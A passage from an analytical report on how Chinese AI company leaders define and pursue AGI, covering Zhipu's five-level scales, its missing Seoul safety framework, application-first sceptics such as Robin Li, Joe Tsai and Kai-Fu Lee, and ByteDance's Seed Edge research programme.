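In their February 2024 interview, Zhang Xiaojun asked Yang about the dangers of AI, which Yu never asked Liang about. When she raised the repeated safety warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how capable the technology would become. He didn't say whether he shared the concern. She then asked what he would do to protect humanity if he ended up running an AI empire. He said it was too early to think about this properly, but that Moonshot was willing to cooperate with others in society and to put more safety measures into its models. He didn't name any measure, budget or team. When she asked what he would least like to see from AGI, he said he was rather optimistic.

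When the Overseas Unicorn interviewers raised interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, Yang replied that a model that almost never made things up would need no explanation, because everything it said would be correct. He thought alignment, or training a model to behave as people want, would also improve with scale if developers found the right data. This answer might be adequate for a chatbot that summarises documents, but it is much weaker for the agents he later decided to build, because an agent can report every fact correctly and still take an action its user would have forbidden.

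In November 2024, when a reporter asked about competition from ByteDance's chatbot, Yang said that achieving AGI would be a great outcome no matter who did it. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, in a podcast summarised by AI Proem, that a few people might control AI if its development went wrong. According to AI Proem, he saw open source as a way to prevent this. But around the time of the podcast he was also calling open release unreasonable for a leading company, so he may have been expressing a hope for the industry rather than a plan for Moonshot.

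Yang's 2025 interviewer asked whether AI would destroy human civilisation. He didn't think so. He said nobody could claim there was no risk, but people could do a lot about it. He didn't offer to slow down or withhold a model in any of these answers, though Moonshot removed cyberattack material from one model's training in October 2026.

### Yan Junjie's AI for everyone

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The company's motto is "Intelligence with Everyone", a theme Yan returned to in his 2025 conference speech. The idea is that ordinary people should be able to use advanced AI and should help shape it by using it. Yang had a similar theory about user data in 2024, but MiniMax built more of its business on that theory.

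MiniMax's best-known early product was Talkie, an app in which people chat with AI characters. It had 20.62 million monthly users in November 2024, according to a translator's note in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*. Moonshot stopped investing in its competing app, Ohai.

In a podcast interview that Chan mentions, Yan explained that his route to AGI is multimodal. MiniMax's video and music models are therefore both products and steps towards AGI. Selling several kinds of model doesn't solve the harder problem of combining their abilities in one, and Yang said in 2024 that nobody had yet proved a design that could do this. MiniMax's users may not help much either. A company can learn what keeps people talking from millions of conversations with fictional characters, but that isn't the same as learning what makes a model more capable. Chan's brief mention of the interview covers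 only Yan's technical route, so it isn't evidence of Yan's views on risk.

### Jiang Daxin's stages

Jiang Daxin left a senior position at Microsoft and founded StepFun in 2023. He has described the route to AGI as a series of stages:

1. Separate models handle text, images and sound.
2. A multimodal model takes in several of these together.
3. One model both understands and generates all of them.
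4. A "world model" predicts how a situation will develop, including what will happen if the system acts.
5. The result is AGI.

In the third stage, a single model both interprets and generates images, so it can use the same knowledge for each. If a company instead connects a model that describes photographs to another that draws, what the first learns about objects won't automatically improve the second one's drawings. Prediction comes next because a system that can generate a realistic continuation of a scene has learned something about how the world behaves.

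Jiang therefore gives images and sound a larger role in his stages than Liang gave them in 2023. Jiang didn't see them as a substitute for scale, and StepFun also trained a trillion-parameter language model in 2024. StepFun has looked for customers among phone and car makers, whose products already have cameras and microphones. Jiang's stages are technical, so there is little in them about how he regards the dangers of the last one.

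### Wang Xiaochuan and the AI doctor

Wang Xiaochuan, who created the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in 2023 as another general-purpose model company. The company released open-weights language models within months. By 2025 he had stopped competing across the whole field and was concentrating on medicine.

Wang kept the larger ambition by arguing that an AI able to do a doctor's work would amount to AGI. The argument has some merit, because a good doctor has to question a patient, interpret images, reason from incomplete evidence and remember a long history. But a system could do all this and still be unable to run a factory or prove a theorem, so it would fall short of Eddie Wu's definition.

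The change gave Baichuan a clearer customer and a goal that patients can understand. It also made the most obvious danger a wrong diagnosis, which hospitals and regulators already have procedures to handle.

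## Zhipu's levels of AGI and its 2024 safety pledge

While Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine, Zhipu kept building general-purpose models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, doubts that specialised models make sense. He suggests that a company with good data from one profession could add it to the training of a general model, which could then answer the specialist questions too. He says general models trained this way often do better than specialised ones. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates the conversation in which Zhang made this argument to Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investment site Xueqiu.

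### A company from a Tsinghua laboratory

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department, where Tang Jie is a professor, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Zhang told Fang that the company began in 2019 with academic applications and some services. It gradually settled on its present business, charging customers to use its models.

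Zhang said AGI had been Zhipu's goal from its first day. He also spoke on a podcast about exploring what AGI is (探索AGI到底是什么, in the Chinese that Chan quotes), which makes AGI a research question for the company as well as something to build. But the founders did not yet know how to reach it. Zhang recalled that they had been using older methods, in which a program first worked out a sentence's structure, nouns and verbs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could answer the sentence directly. Zhipu's team concluded only then that large language models might be a turning point.

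Zhang told Fang that AGI has no authoritative definition but is probably achievable if people define it sensibly. He said one common view is that AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. A company that accepts this definition can list those abilities and improve its models at each. He said Zhipu has its own definition but didn't state it.

Zhang's commercial reasoning differs from that of Liang Wenfeng, who wanted Chinese companies to stop relying on other people's inventions. Zhang said that American firms concentrate on going "from zero to one" and Chinese firms on the later steps that spread a technology widely, and he thought this might continue for a long time. He compared the Chinese approach to laying eggs along the way, because each stage of progress has to be useful to somebody. He also said that Zhipu would take whatever form the market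 needed while it pursued AGI, and that it gives up other lines of business to stay focused.

### Two versions of the five levels

Zhipu's executives have described two different sets of five levels leading to AGI. Zhang Fan, then chief operating officer, presented one at a December 2024 conference that the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2024) organised and wrote up. Zhang Peng gave the other to Fang.

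| Level | Zhang Fan, December 2024 | Zhang Peng, interview with Fang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | Knowledge learning and compression |
| 2 | Solving complex problems | Reasoning |
| 3 | Using tools | Self-learning |
| 4 | Self-learning | Rudimentary consciousness |
| 5 | Surpassing humans | Full consciousness |

The first two levels are much the same in both versions. "Compression" means finding patterns that let a model reproduce the knowledge in its training text from fewer numbers, since it cannot store all the text word for word. Zhang Fan said Zhipu was already doing very well at the first level, and that the second was appearing in models comparable to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

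At Zhang Fan's third level, an agent can operate the screen of a phone, a computer or even a car as a person would. The fourth level is self-learning. At the fifth, AI can investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

Zhang Peng's version leaves out tool use and moves self-learning down to the third level. He thought current large models were about midway through it. The last two levels concern consciousness, which he said is the real difference between people and machines, because a person knows "I am me" and AI obviously doesn't yet.

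Zhang Peng discusses DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, so he gave his version after Zhang Fan's talk. But he introduced it as something "we once" drew up, so he may have been recalling an older scheme rather than revising Zhang Fan's. Either way, a claim that a Zhipu model has reached "level 3" could mean that it can use a phone or that it can teach itself.

The two scales differ even more at the fifth level. Zhang Fan's ends in something like superintelligence, while Zhang Peng's ends in consciousness, which many philosophers think no test of behaviour can establish. Neither seems to require the other, since a system could discover a law of physics without being conscious, and a dog is presumably conscious but knows no physics.

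It is also unclear where AGI falls among the five levels. By the common definition that Zhang Peng described, a system would qualify once it performed as well as an average person across many tasks. It might do that at his third level, without being conscious. But he called the five levels the path to AGI, which suggests that AGI comes at the end. If so, Zhipu's goal is a fully conscious machine, which is far more than Eddie Wu or OpenAI require in their definitions.

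### A coding agent on the scale

Suppose a programmer asks a current coding agent to find out why an online shop applies some discount codes twice. The agent reads the complaint, searches the code and writes a test that reproduces the bug. Its first fix breaks the refund system, so it tries another, runs all the tests again and submits the change.

On Zhang Fan's scale, this agent clearly passes the first three levels. It understands the complaint, solves a problem with several steps and uses tools. Whether it reaches the fourth depends on what counts as self-learning, and there are at least four candidates:

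- The agent learns from the failed repair while it is working, but the model's parameters stay the same and the lesson disappears when the session ends.
- It saves a note about refunds and reads the note before its next job. It now does better work with an unchanged model.
- Zhipu collects thousands of successful repairs and trains its next model on them. The new model is better, but people selected the data and ran the training.
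- The model adjusts its own parameters after each job and keeps what it has learned.

Only the last is indisputably self-learning, and it is also continual learning in the strict sense. A strict definition of self-learning would therefore put the agent at level 3 on Zhang Fan's scale and level 2 on Zhang Peng's, while a looser definition would put it one level higher on each. Zhang Peng's estimate that models are midway through self-learning would fit an agent that saves notes, but he gave no criteria for the stages within a level.

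AI may also reach the levels out of order. An agent that proved an important new theorem in one session and then forgot it would meet part of Zhang Fan's description of level 5 without satisfying the strict reading of level 4.

Consciousness is even harder to judge. The agent can tell its own code changes from a colleague's and correctly report which company made it. Zhang Peng presumably means more than this by knowing "I am me", but he didn't say what an AI would have to do to convince him.

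Both scales measure only ability. Neither executive attached a test or a safeguard to any level, including self-learning. That level should matter a great deal for safety, because a model that keeps changing after its release may no longer behave as it did when the company tested it. Zhipu had promised in May 2024 to write a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules saying which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them.

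### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates their publication to 21 May. The copy in the policy database AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

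The commitments are voluntary. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, set out the main promises:

1. Assess a model's risks at every stage of its life.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
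3. Explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Do not develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep them there.
5. Publish the thresholds in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The fourth promise is a plain commitment to hold back for safety, in development as well as release. A company might decide, for instance, that giving a beginner real help in making a biological weapon is an intolerable risk. If testers found that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards and test again. If the safeguards failed, it would have to withhold the model and perhaps stop work on it. The promise is especially demanding for a company that publishes its models' weights, because outsiders can retrain a model to remove its refusals.

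However, each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that it never has to stop. Without a published framework, nobody outside the company can tell whether the thresholds are reasonable or whether a model has crossed them.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation. The Paris summit was due the following week, so the new signatories had only days to publish a framework if the original deadline applied to them. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety.

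### Whether Zhipu published a framework

The evidence conflicts, partly because Zhipu has given conflicting answers. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released in July 2025, Zhipu said it had published its framework and was implementing it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) repeated this status in a table that November.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came to a different conclusion. In December 2025, its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Zhipu among the companies that had signed the pledge in Seoul but not yet published a framework. Then, in the survey for the 2026 index, Zhipu itself chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

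The later answer is more believable. A company has little reason to deny having published a document that would improve its grade, and METR looked for such documents and found none from Zhipu. The person who completed the 2025 survey may have counted an internal policy, or some other public document, as the framework. The November table probably relied on that person's answer. So Zhipu almost certainly missed the February 2025 deadline, and it still had no published framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

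Signatories outside China also missed the pledge's deadline for publishing a framework. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies had published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including all three Chinese signatories and France's Mistral, had published nothing comparable.

### What can be compared with the promise

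There is no framework, so there are no thresholds to examine and no rule for stopping. But in its survey answers, Zhipu describes some of the practices a framework would normally cover.

Zhipu's clearest answers concern tests in which a developer deliberately trains its model to be good at a dangerous task, to find out how much harm someone else could do with it. These tests are particularly useful for models with open weights, since anyone can give them the same training. In 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had run such tests in five areas: biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. In 2026 it reported running them in only one, deception and autonomy. The answers refer to different models, and autonomy is the area most relevant to loss of control. But by its own account, Zhipu had stopped running these tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which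 are among the dangers that safety frameworks most often cover.

Zhipu's answers about emergencies were stronger. It said in both years that it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and that it had tested this. By 2026 it had also carried out a live emergency drill. OpenAI gave a similar account of its ability to withdraw a model. But a rollback does not affect copies of Zhipu's open-weights models that have already been downloaded.

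In 2025 Zhipu said it had a written policy of telling regulators when a model crossed the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. The policy counts in Zhipu's favour, but outsiders cannot judge how much it covers without knowing the threshold. Asked in the survey how many people worked on technical safety research, Zhipu said the matter was confidential.

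The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers gave Zhipu a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba's cloud business, which had never signed the Seoul commitments. The index attributes both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative on safety. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology and its reviewers grade severely (Anthropic came first with a C+), so the match between the two grades is more informative than how low they are.

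### Zhipu's explanation, and its chief executive's signature

Zhipu gave no reason for the missing framework when it answered the survey. It did explain why it had not published a closely related plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. The company said in both years that it had such a plan internally.

In 2025 Zhipu said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not yet reached AGI. In 2026 it said that the field was developing fast and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. Waiting until its models reach AGI would leave outsiders little time to find mistakes in the plan. The 2025 reason also doesn't excuse the missing framework, because the Seoul commitments cover severe risks from frontier models whether or not anyone calls them AGI. The 2026 reason is better, since nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than today's. But Anthropic,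 OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks despite the same uncertainty, and later revised them.

The index's reviewers were harsher about Zhipu's wider strategy for catastrophic risk. They said leaving the matter entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

Zhang Peng has gone much further than his company. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. None of the chief executives of the other eight companies in the index signed it. His signature is an unusually clear endorsement of restraint on safety grounds from the head of a Chinese AI company.

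Zhang can sign the letter and pursue AGI without contradicting himself if AGI means roughly human-level ability and Zhipu stops there. But the fifth level of Zhang Fan's scale is surpassing humans. The company's plans also didn't become more cautious after the letter. In July 2026, Zhipu announced a programme that paired "fully self training" models with security constraints meant to grow with their abilities, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

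Zhang was also more relaxed in his conversation with Fang. When Fang asked about job losses, Zhang said that AI was a real challenge because humans had never lived alongside anything like it. But he said that people had adapted to every earlier upheaval, and that AI might even speed up human evolution. He accepted that nobody can explain exactly why a large model works, but he treated this as a question about reproducing intelligence, not as a danger. He didn't mention loss of control, spending on safety or any situation in which Zhipu would hold a model back.

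The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that leaders of Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had become more explicit about risks to human survival, but that none of the four companies had turned this into quantitative safety plans.

### The Chinese industry's own commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, Chinese companies made separate safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance presented them as a domestic initiative, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to have testers attack their models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security.

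None of these three shared promises would require a company to hold back a dangerous model. A developer could red-team a model, find that it helps with cyberattacks, report the result honestly, assign a committee to the problem and still publish the weights. The Seoul promise on thresholds would require the company to decide in advance how much help with attacks is unacceptable, and to withhold the model if it could not reduce the danger.

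The Carnegie Endowment thought the similarities could lead to further agreement between Chinese and foreign companies at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the stricter Seoul commitments just before the summit, but by December 2025 neither had published a framework or said what would make it stop.

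## The executives who put applications before AGI

Zhipu drew up levels leading to AGI and promised to plan for the dangers. Robin Li, the founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, told TIME in November 2025 that he doesn't think about AGI a lot. Baidu trains its own Ernie models, but Li said it does so to solve problems in its applications.

Li is a leading advocate of the view that companies should put AI to profitable use now instead of spending on a race to AGI. ChinaTalk describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who talk about AGI constantly without believing in it. Li and those who share his view are open about their doubts. Some think AGI is far away, while others expect it fairly soon but think their own company can't afford to chase it.

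### Robin Li's case against one model for everything

In November 2023 Li told an industry event in Shenzhen that constantly redeveloping large foundation models was "an enormous waste of social resources", according to Confino (2023). A foundation model is a general model on which others can build products. Baidu had launched its own, Ernie, that March, so it stood to gain if developers built on Ernie instead of training a rival.

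Li told a Paris conference in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, NBC Bay Area reported. He defined AGI as a computer as smart as a human. That July, he urged Chinese developers to compete in applications, saying that both open and closed models are useless without them (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*).

By the TIME interview, he was questioning the concept of AGI as well as its date. He wasn't convinced that one model could be better than everyone at everything. He said even someone as smart as Einstein will struggle to solve a problem without knowing it exists. He thought the value lay in China's many uses for AI that Americans don't know they need. Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 with particular uses in mind. For example, it worked on the model's ability to write persuasive scripts for "digital humans" that sell goods on livestreams.

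The Einstein comparison shows that a clever system needs information about the factory it is meant to help, but not that the system must be specialised, since an engineer could describe the problem to a general model. Li also sets a higher bar for AGI than OpenAI does, since a system could meet OpenAI's economic definition without being the best at everything.

### Joe Tsai, Tencent, Zhu Xiaohu and Kai-Fu Lee

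Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, objects to the idea of an AI race. In All-In's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI's Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*, recorded in September 2025, he defined winning as adopting AI faster rather than having the strongest model. He doubted that the leading model would pull ahead the way the biggest marketplace does, where each new seller makes it more useful to buyers. He said AGI was probably twenty years off, because a general system must apply principles to situations it has never seen.

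In March 2026 Tsai told the China Development Forum that the ultimate goal was wide use of AI for society's benefit, not the most advanced model, according to Chen and Zheng, in *Alibaba Chairman Joseph Tsai Says AI's Ultimate Aim Is Broad Social Benefit*. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should race each other in AI but countries shouldn't. Wang Jian, a pioneer of Alibaba's cloud business, rejects the labels AGI and ASI because he says they just mean more capability, according to Benzinga's *Alibaba Cloud Pioneer Says He Doesn't Like AGI, ASI Classifications*.

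Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said at Davos in January 2026 that different models serve different purposes, though people tend to imagine AGI as "one big super system". Tencent (2026) presents this as a reason to offer customers a choice of models, which is what Tong's business sells. He wasn't saying that AGI is impossible or far away.

The investor Zhu Xiaohu, whose approach Liang Wenfeng considered better suited to making money quickly, advises startups not to train foundation models. He is nearly as critical of applications, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*. He thinks a company can gain a lasting advantage only if it is deeply integrated into its customers' work or owns something rivals lack, such as hardware or specialised data. His objection is about how startups should spend their money, and it doesn't depend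 on when AGI arrives.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the startup 01.AI in 2023, does expect AGI. In December 2024 he thought it likely in seven years, according to *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024). By February 2026 he expected that within two to three years AI could complete 90% of human tasks, according to a summary of his talk, *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026).

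| Speaker | Is AGI near? | Is pursuing it worth the cost? | Can a Chinese firm win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li | No, and it may not exist as a single model | Not for Baidu | Baidu can't match American spending on training |
| Joe Tsai | No, probably twenty years away | Alibaba should spend heavily on AI, but for wide use | There is no race to win |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Yes | Only for a company with huge resources | The lead will keep changing hands |

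### Four premises and the replies to them

The argument for putting applications first has four premises: models are becoming interchangeable, profit comes from using them, China's advantages are its industry and its users, and Chinese companies are short of compute. The founders who pursue AGI have an answer to each premise.

Lee told Eleanor Olcott of the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months on average. He said the gap had shrunk to about three months when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had since grown to perhaps twelve. He compared Chinese companies to a study group whose members publish their models and learn from each other's. If he is right, a business that can wait a few months has little reason to train its own model.

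Liang answered that copying takes time even without secrets. In the 2024 interview ChinaTalk translated, he gave the example of Nvidia, whose rivals would have to build a team and then catch up with the next generation of chips. Lee himself described a more serious objection, which he attributed to OpenAI, that AGI may arrive in a sudden jump and leave every other company behind. Lee expects gradual progress, but if he is wrong, a six-month delay could be decisive.

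Sharing models also depends on some companies continuing to train new ones. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), Tsai says a company can afford to give its models away if it earns money from cloud services and applications, while a company that only makes models will struggle. But many Chinese companies now use models from DeepSeek, whose founder wanted to reach AGI and put research before sales. Companies that advise putting applications first have benefited from his decision to prioritize research instead.

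Li's claim about profit is a forecast. He described the industry as a pyramid in which chips take most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much and applications even less. He called this unhealthy, because applications must eventually pay for the chips and models beneath them or the bubble will burst. Liang thought in 2024 that it was still too early for applications. Zhang Peng argued that general models often beat specialised ones. If he is right, application companies are also at risk, because the next general model may do what their customers now pay them for.

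In a speech in Italy in October 2026, Tsai said that China accounts for about 30% of the world's industrial output and that its factories have collected valuable manufacturing data that could train AI models, Yicai reported. That data would also help a company pursuing AGI. Lee expects China to lead in consumer applications but lag behind America in business use, because Chinese companies don't like paying for subscriptions. That reluctance weakens the case for relying on factories as customers.

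Estimates of how far Chinese business has adopted AI also depend on what counts as adoption. In 2025 Tsai cited a survey, without naming it, that found the share of Chinese firms using AI had risen from 8% to nearly half in a year. Lee thinks perhaps one company in a hundred is ready for the reorganisation he recommends. Both could be right, since a firm with a single chatbot counts as using AI.

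All sides accept that compute is scarce. Li said Chinese AI chips were probably two or three generations behind American ones, and that Chinese developers had responded by making models much cheaper to run. Liang concluded from the same shortage that DeepSeek had to invent better model structures on the way to AGI. Popular applications also need a lot of compute, because every answer uses some. The shortage is therefore a good reason to be efficient, but it doesn't settle whether a company should use the savings for research or for products.

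### 01.AI gives up its largest model

In May 2024 Lee wanted 01.AI to become the Microsoft of the AGI era. The company had just released Yi-Large and planned a bigger model, Yi-X-Large. Within weeks he dropped the plan because Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap. He explained the decision to the Chinese outlet LatePost, whose interview appears in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025).

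According to TMTPost (2024), Lee launched Yi-Lightning, a smaller and faster model, in October 2024 and said 01.AI would "never abandon pre-training", the first and most expensive stage of building a model. In January 2025 01.AI and Alibaba set up a joint laboratory, and most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff became Alibaba employees. The move involved around 60 pre-training staff, according to Yicai's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*. Lee denied selling the team and said 01.AI would still train models of moderate size.

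Lee's reasons were mostly financial. He estimated that the 5,000 to 10,000 chips needed for huge models cost $200–300 million a year. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan (about $13.6 million), so the chips alone would have cost roughly 15 to 22 times its revenue. He thought a startup losing even five times its revenue would fail the test investors were beginning to apply.

He also thought that scaling brought diminishing returns. For example, he said going from one chip to ten might give the value of 9.5, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000, which is three times the result for ten times the hardware. A company that expects AGI to be worth trillions might still pay for that hardware, but a startup with 01.AI's income couldn't.

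Lee still saw a use for very large models as "teachers", which label data and generate examples to train a smaller "student" model. Under the new arrangement, Alibaba would train the teacher and 01.AI would build on the student. He argued that step-by-step reasoning made speed even more important. A ten-step answer takes 10 seconds from a model that needs one second per step, but 50 seconds from a model that needs five.

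Lee said 01.AI should not be obsessed with training its own models, even smaller ones, once its results were no better than open-source ones. After DeepSeek's success, Chinese chief executives began asking for its models in late January 2025, and Lee made them 01.AI's "primary bet", according to The Decoder. He now said that only a company with hundreds of millions of users could justify pre-training. TechNode (2025) reported that in March he predicted only three major Chinese model developers would remain: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

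By 2026, 01.AI was choosing open-source models and adapting them for banks, insurers, and mining and energy companies. It charged enough to cover the cost of strategy work and earned more only if the client's business improved. Putting applications first had turned a company that trained models into something closer to a consultancy. This also made it harder to keep people who wanted to work on AGI, which Lee mentioned as one reason staff had left.

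Lee was right that large companies would carry on. Alibaba (2026) announced in September that future Qwen models would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### Who had moved by 2026

Lee changed course first because of money and then because of DeepSeek, while he came to expect very capable AI sooner. Tencent became willing to spend more on AI. Sun (2026), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*, writes that the company's traditional strategy is to hold back at first and strike later. The same article quotes Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, as saying that AI was the only business line then worth significant investment. Competition probably prompted the change, since ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek were the two most used AI apps in China.

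In March 2026 Tencent said it would at least double its spending on its Hunyuan models and new AI products that year, even though profits might grow more slowly than revenue, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2026). It had also hired Yao Shunyu, who talks about AGI much more readily than Tong does. The spending doesn't prove that Tencent's leaders now believe in AGI, because they could still see AI as a way to improve the company's games, advertising and messaging.

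Tsai's 2025 warning about data centres is consistent with his later support for AI investment, because he was criticising speculative building, not investment by a company that could use the capacity itself. In March 2025 he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in data centres that developers were building without firm customers, Fortune (2025) reported. A month earlier, Alibaba had promised to spend more than $53 billion over three years. By June 2026 he was saying that China had underinvested in AI infrastructure and that Alibaba was "all in", according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026).

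Li's scepticism had, if anything, deepened between 2023 and the end of 2025.

### "Value creation" and "machine thinking" at Alibaba

Tsai and Eddie Wu both spoke at Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2026. Tsai said the event's theme, "Intelligence Goes Beyond", meant guiding AI from technological breakthroughs "toward value creation". Wu, who has named superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal, estimated that the total amount of thinking done by machines was less than 3% of all human thinking and suggested it could eventually reach 1,000 times human capacity.

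Going from 3% to 1,000 times is an increase of more than 33,000-fold. But Wu's figures measure the quantity of machine thinking, which could grow that much without any machine being smarter than a person. In this passage he was closer to Tsai than his talk of superintelligence suggests. He called intelligence a commodity that companies could supply at scale, then immediately gave a target for Alibaba's data centres.

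The two men still disagree about the future of AI. A year earlier, Tsai had praised small models for phones and laptops and put AGI twenty years away, in the same month that Wu set out his route to superintelligence. Tsai's date fits awkwardly with his estimate that the potential market for AI is $50 trillion, or half the world's economic output, because AI produces "units of human intelligence". AI that did half the world's work would come close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. The two estimates would be compatible if AI mostly assisted workers or took decades to capture the market.

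Wu runs Alibaba, so his view is probably the better guide to what it will build. The announcement that quoted both men also reported an experiment in recursive self-improvement, which is closer to Wu's ambitions than to Tsai's.

### Cost, timing and danger

The sceptics are cautious almost entirely because of cost and timing. Lee cancelled Yi-X-Large for commercial reasons and didn't say the model might have been dangerous. In the remarks described above, Tong and Zhu discussed customers and investments, not harm.

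Li complained in May 2024 that AI wasn't improving fast enough, according to Yicai. In 2025 he told TIME that there should be guardrails, but regulators should stay half a step behind the technology to avoid slowing it down. He recalled the American calls in 2023 to delay foundation models by six months and said that nothing really happened in China. He acknowledged that AI would put pressure on jobs in the near term.

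When one of the All-In hosts asked Tsai whether people in China feared an out-of-control superintelligence, he said officials didn't talk about it much because they believed they could control it better than American society could. He mentioned "some lingering fears" without saying whether he shared them, then moved on to his twenty-year estimate, which is a reason to worry less now but doesn't address whether superintelligence can be controlled.

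Of these executives, Lee has addressed the danger of runaway AI most directly. In February 2026 he discussed Geoffrey Hinton's concern about it and recommended treating safety as an engineering problem. In *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee*, Lee (2026) mentions explainability and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running a system safely, and advises against "lingering in fear". None of the executives said how much their company budgets for safety, how many staff work on it, or what finding would make them withhold a model.

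Lee also told Olcott it was "almost certain" that a future bad outcome from AI would come from an American company. He argued that a winner-take-all race makes companies less careful, and that American models are more dangerous because they are more powerful. This could have been a safety case for putting applications first, though Lee didn't give it as a reason for 01.AI's retreat. His confidence is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese companies match American models after about six months and publish the weights, a dangerous ability that appears first in America could soon be available in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

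## ByteDance's long-term research programme from 2025

In January 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, started Seed Edge, a programme for AGI research that might take years to produce anything. ByteDance also runs Doubao, one of the most used AI apps in China, so it could have concentrated on applications, as Robin Li recommends.

Seed Edge belongs to Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's AI models. ByteDance founded Seed in 2023, and the team has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, according to the company's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Edge Research Project for General Intelligence*. 邓 and 张 (2026) write in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Seed is an independent unit whose head reports directly to top management and whose staff have their own share scheme.

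### Why ByteDance started it

ByteDance was late to large language models. In a memo to employees, its chief executive, Liang Rubo, discussed how the company had missed the AI wave (Lim, 2024). ByteDance then tried to catch up by developing models quickly with fewer resources. Seed Edge instead put long-term research first, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025), which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had personally consulted experts and encouraged work on basic questions.

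A company that follows others depends on them to find the next method, and may notice it too late. Zhu Wenjia, who leads the later stages of model training at Seed, gave an example in a speech in December 2026. He said that by the second half of 2024 the leading foreign laboratories had already bet on letting models compute for longer before answering, and that AI then improved at coding faster than Seed expected. The full text of the speech is in 凤凰网's *字节Seed首次披露AGI路线* (2026).

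### Directions, reviews and compute

In its launch notice, ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), the team set out five directions:

1. **Reasoning.** Researchers would try reinforcement learning with as much compute as companies normally spend on pre-training.
2. **Perception.** A model would learn from raw data about the world, so that the limits of language would not limit its intelligence. This direction included world models.
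3. **Hardware.** Researchers would design models around the next generation of chips. Seed argued that transformers, the standard design, owe much of their efficiency to how well they suit today's graphics chips.
4. **Learning methods.** Researchers would look for something more efficient than predicting the next token, and than backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error.
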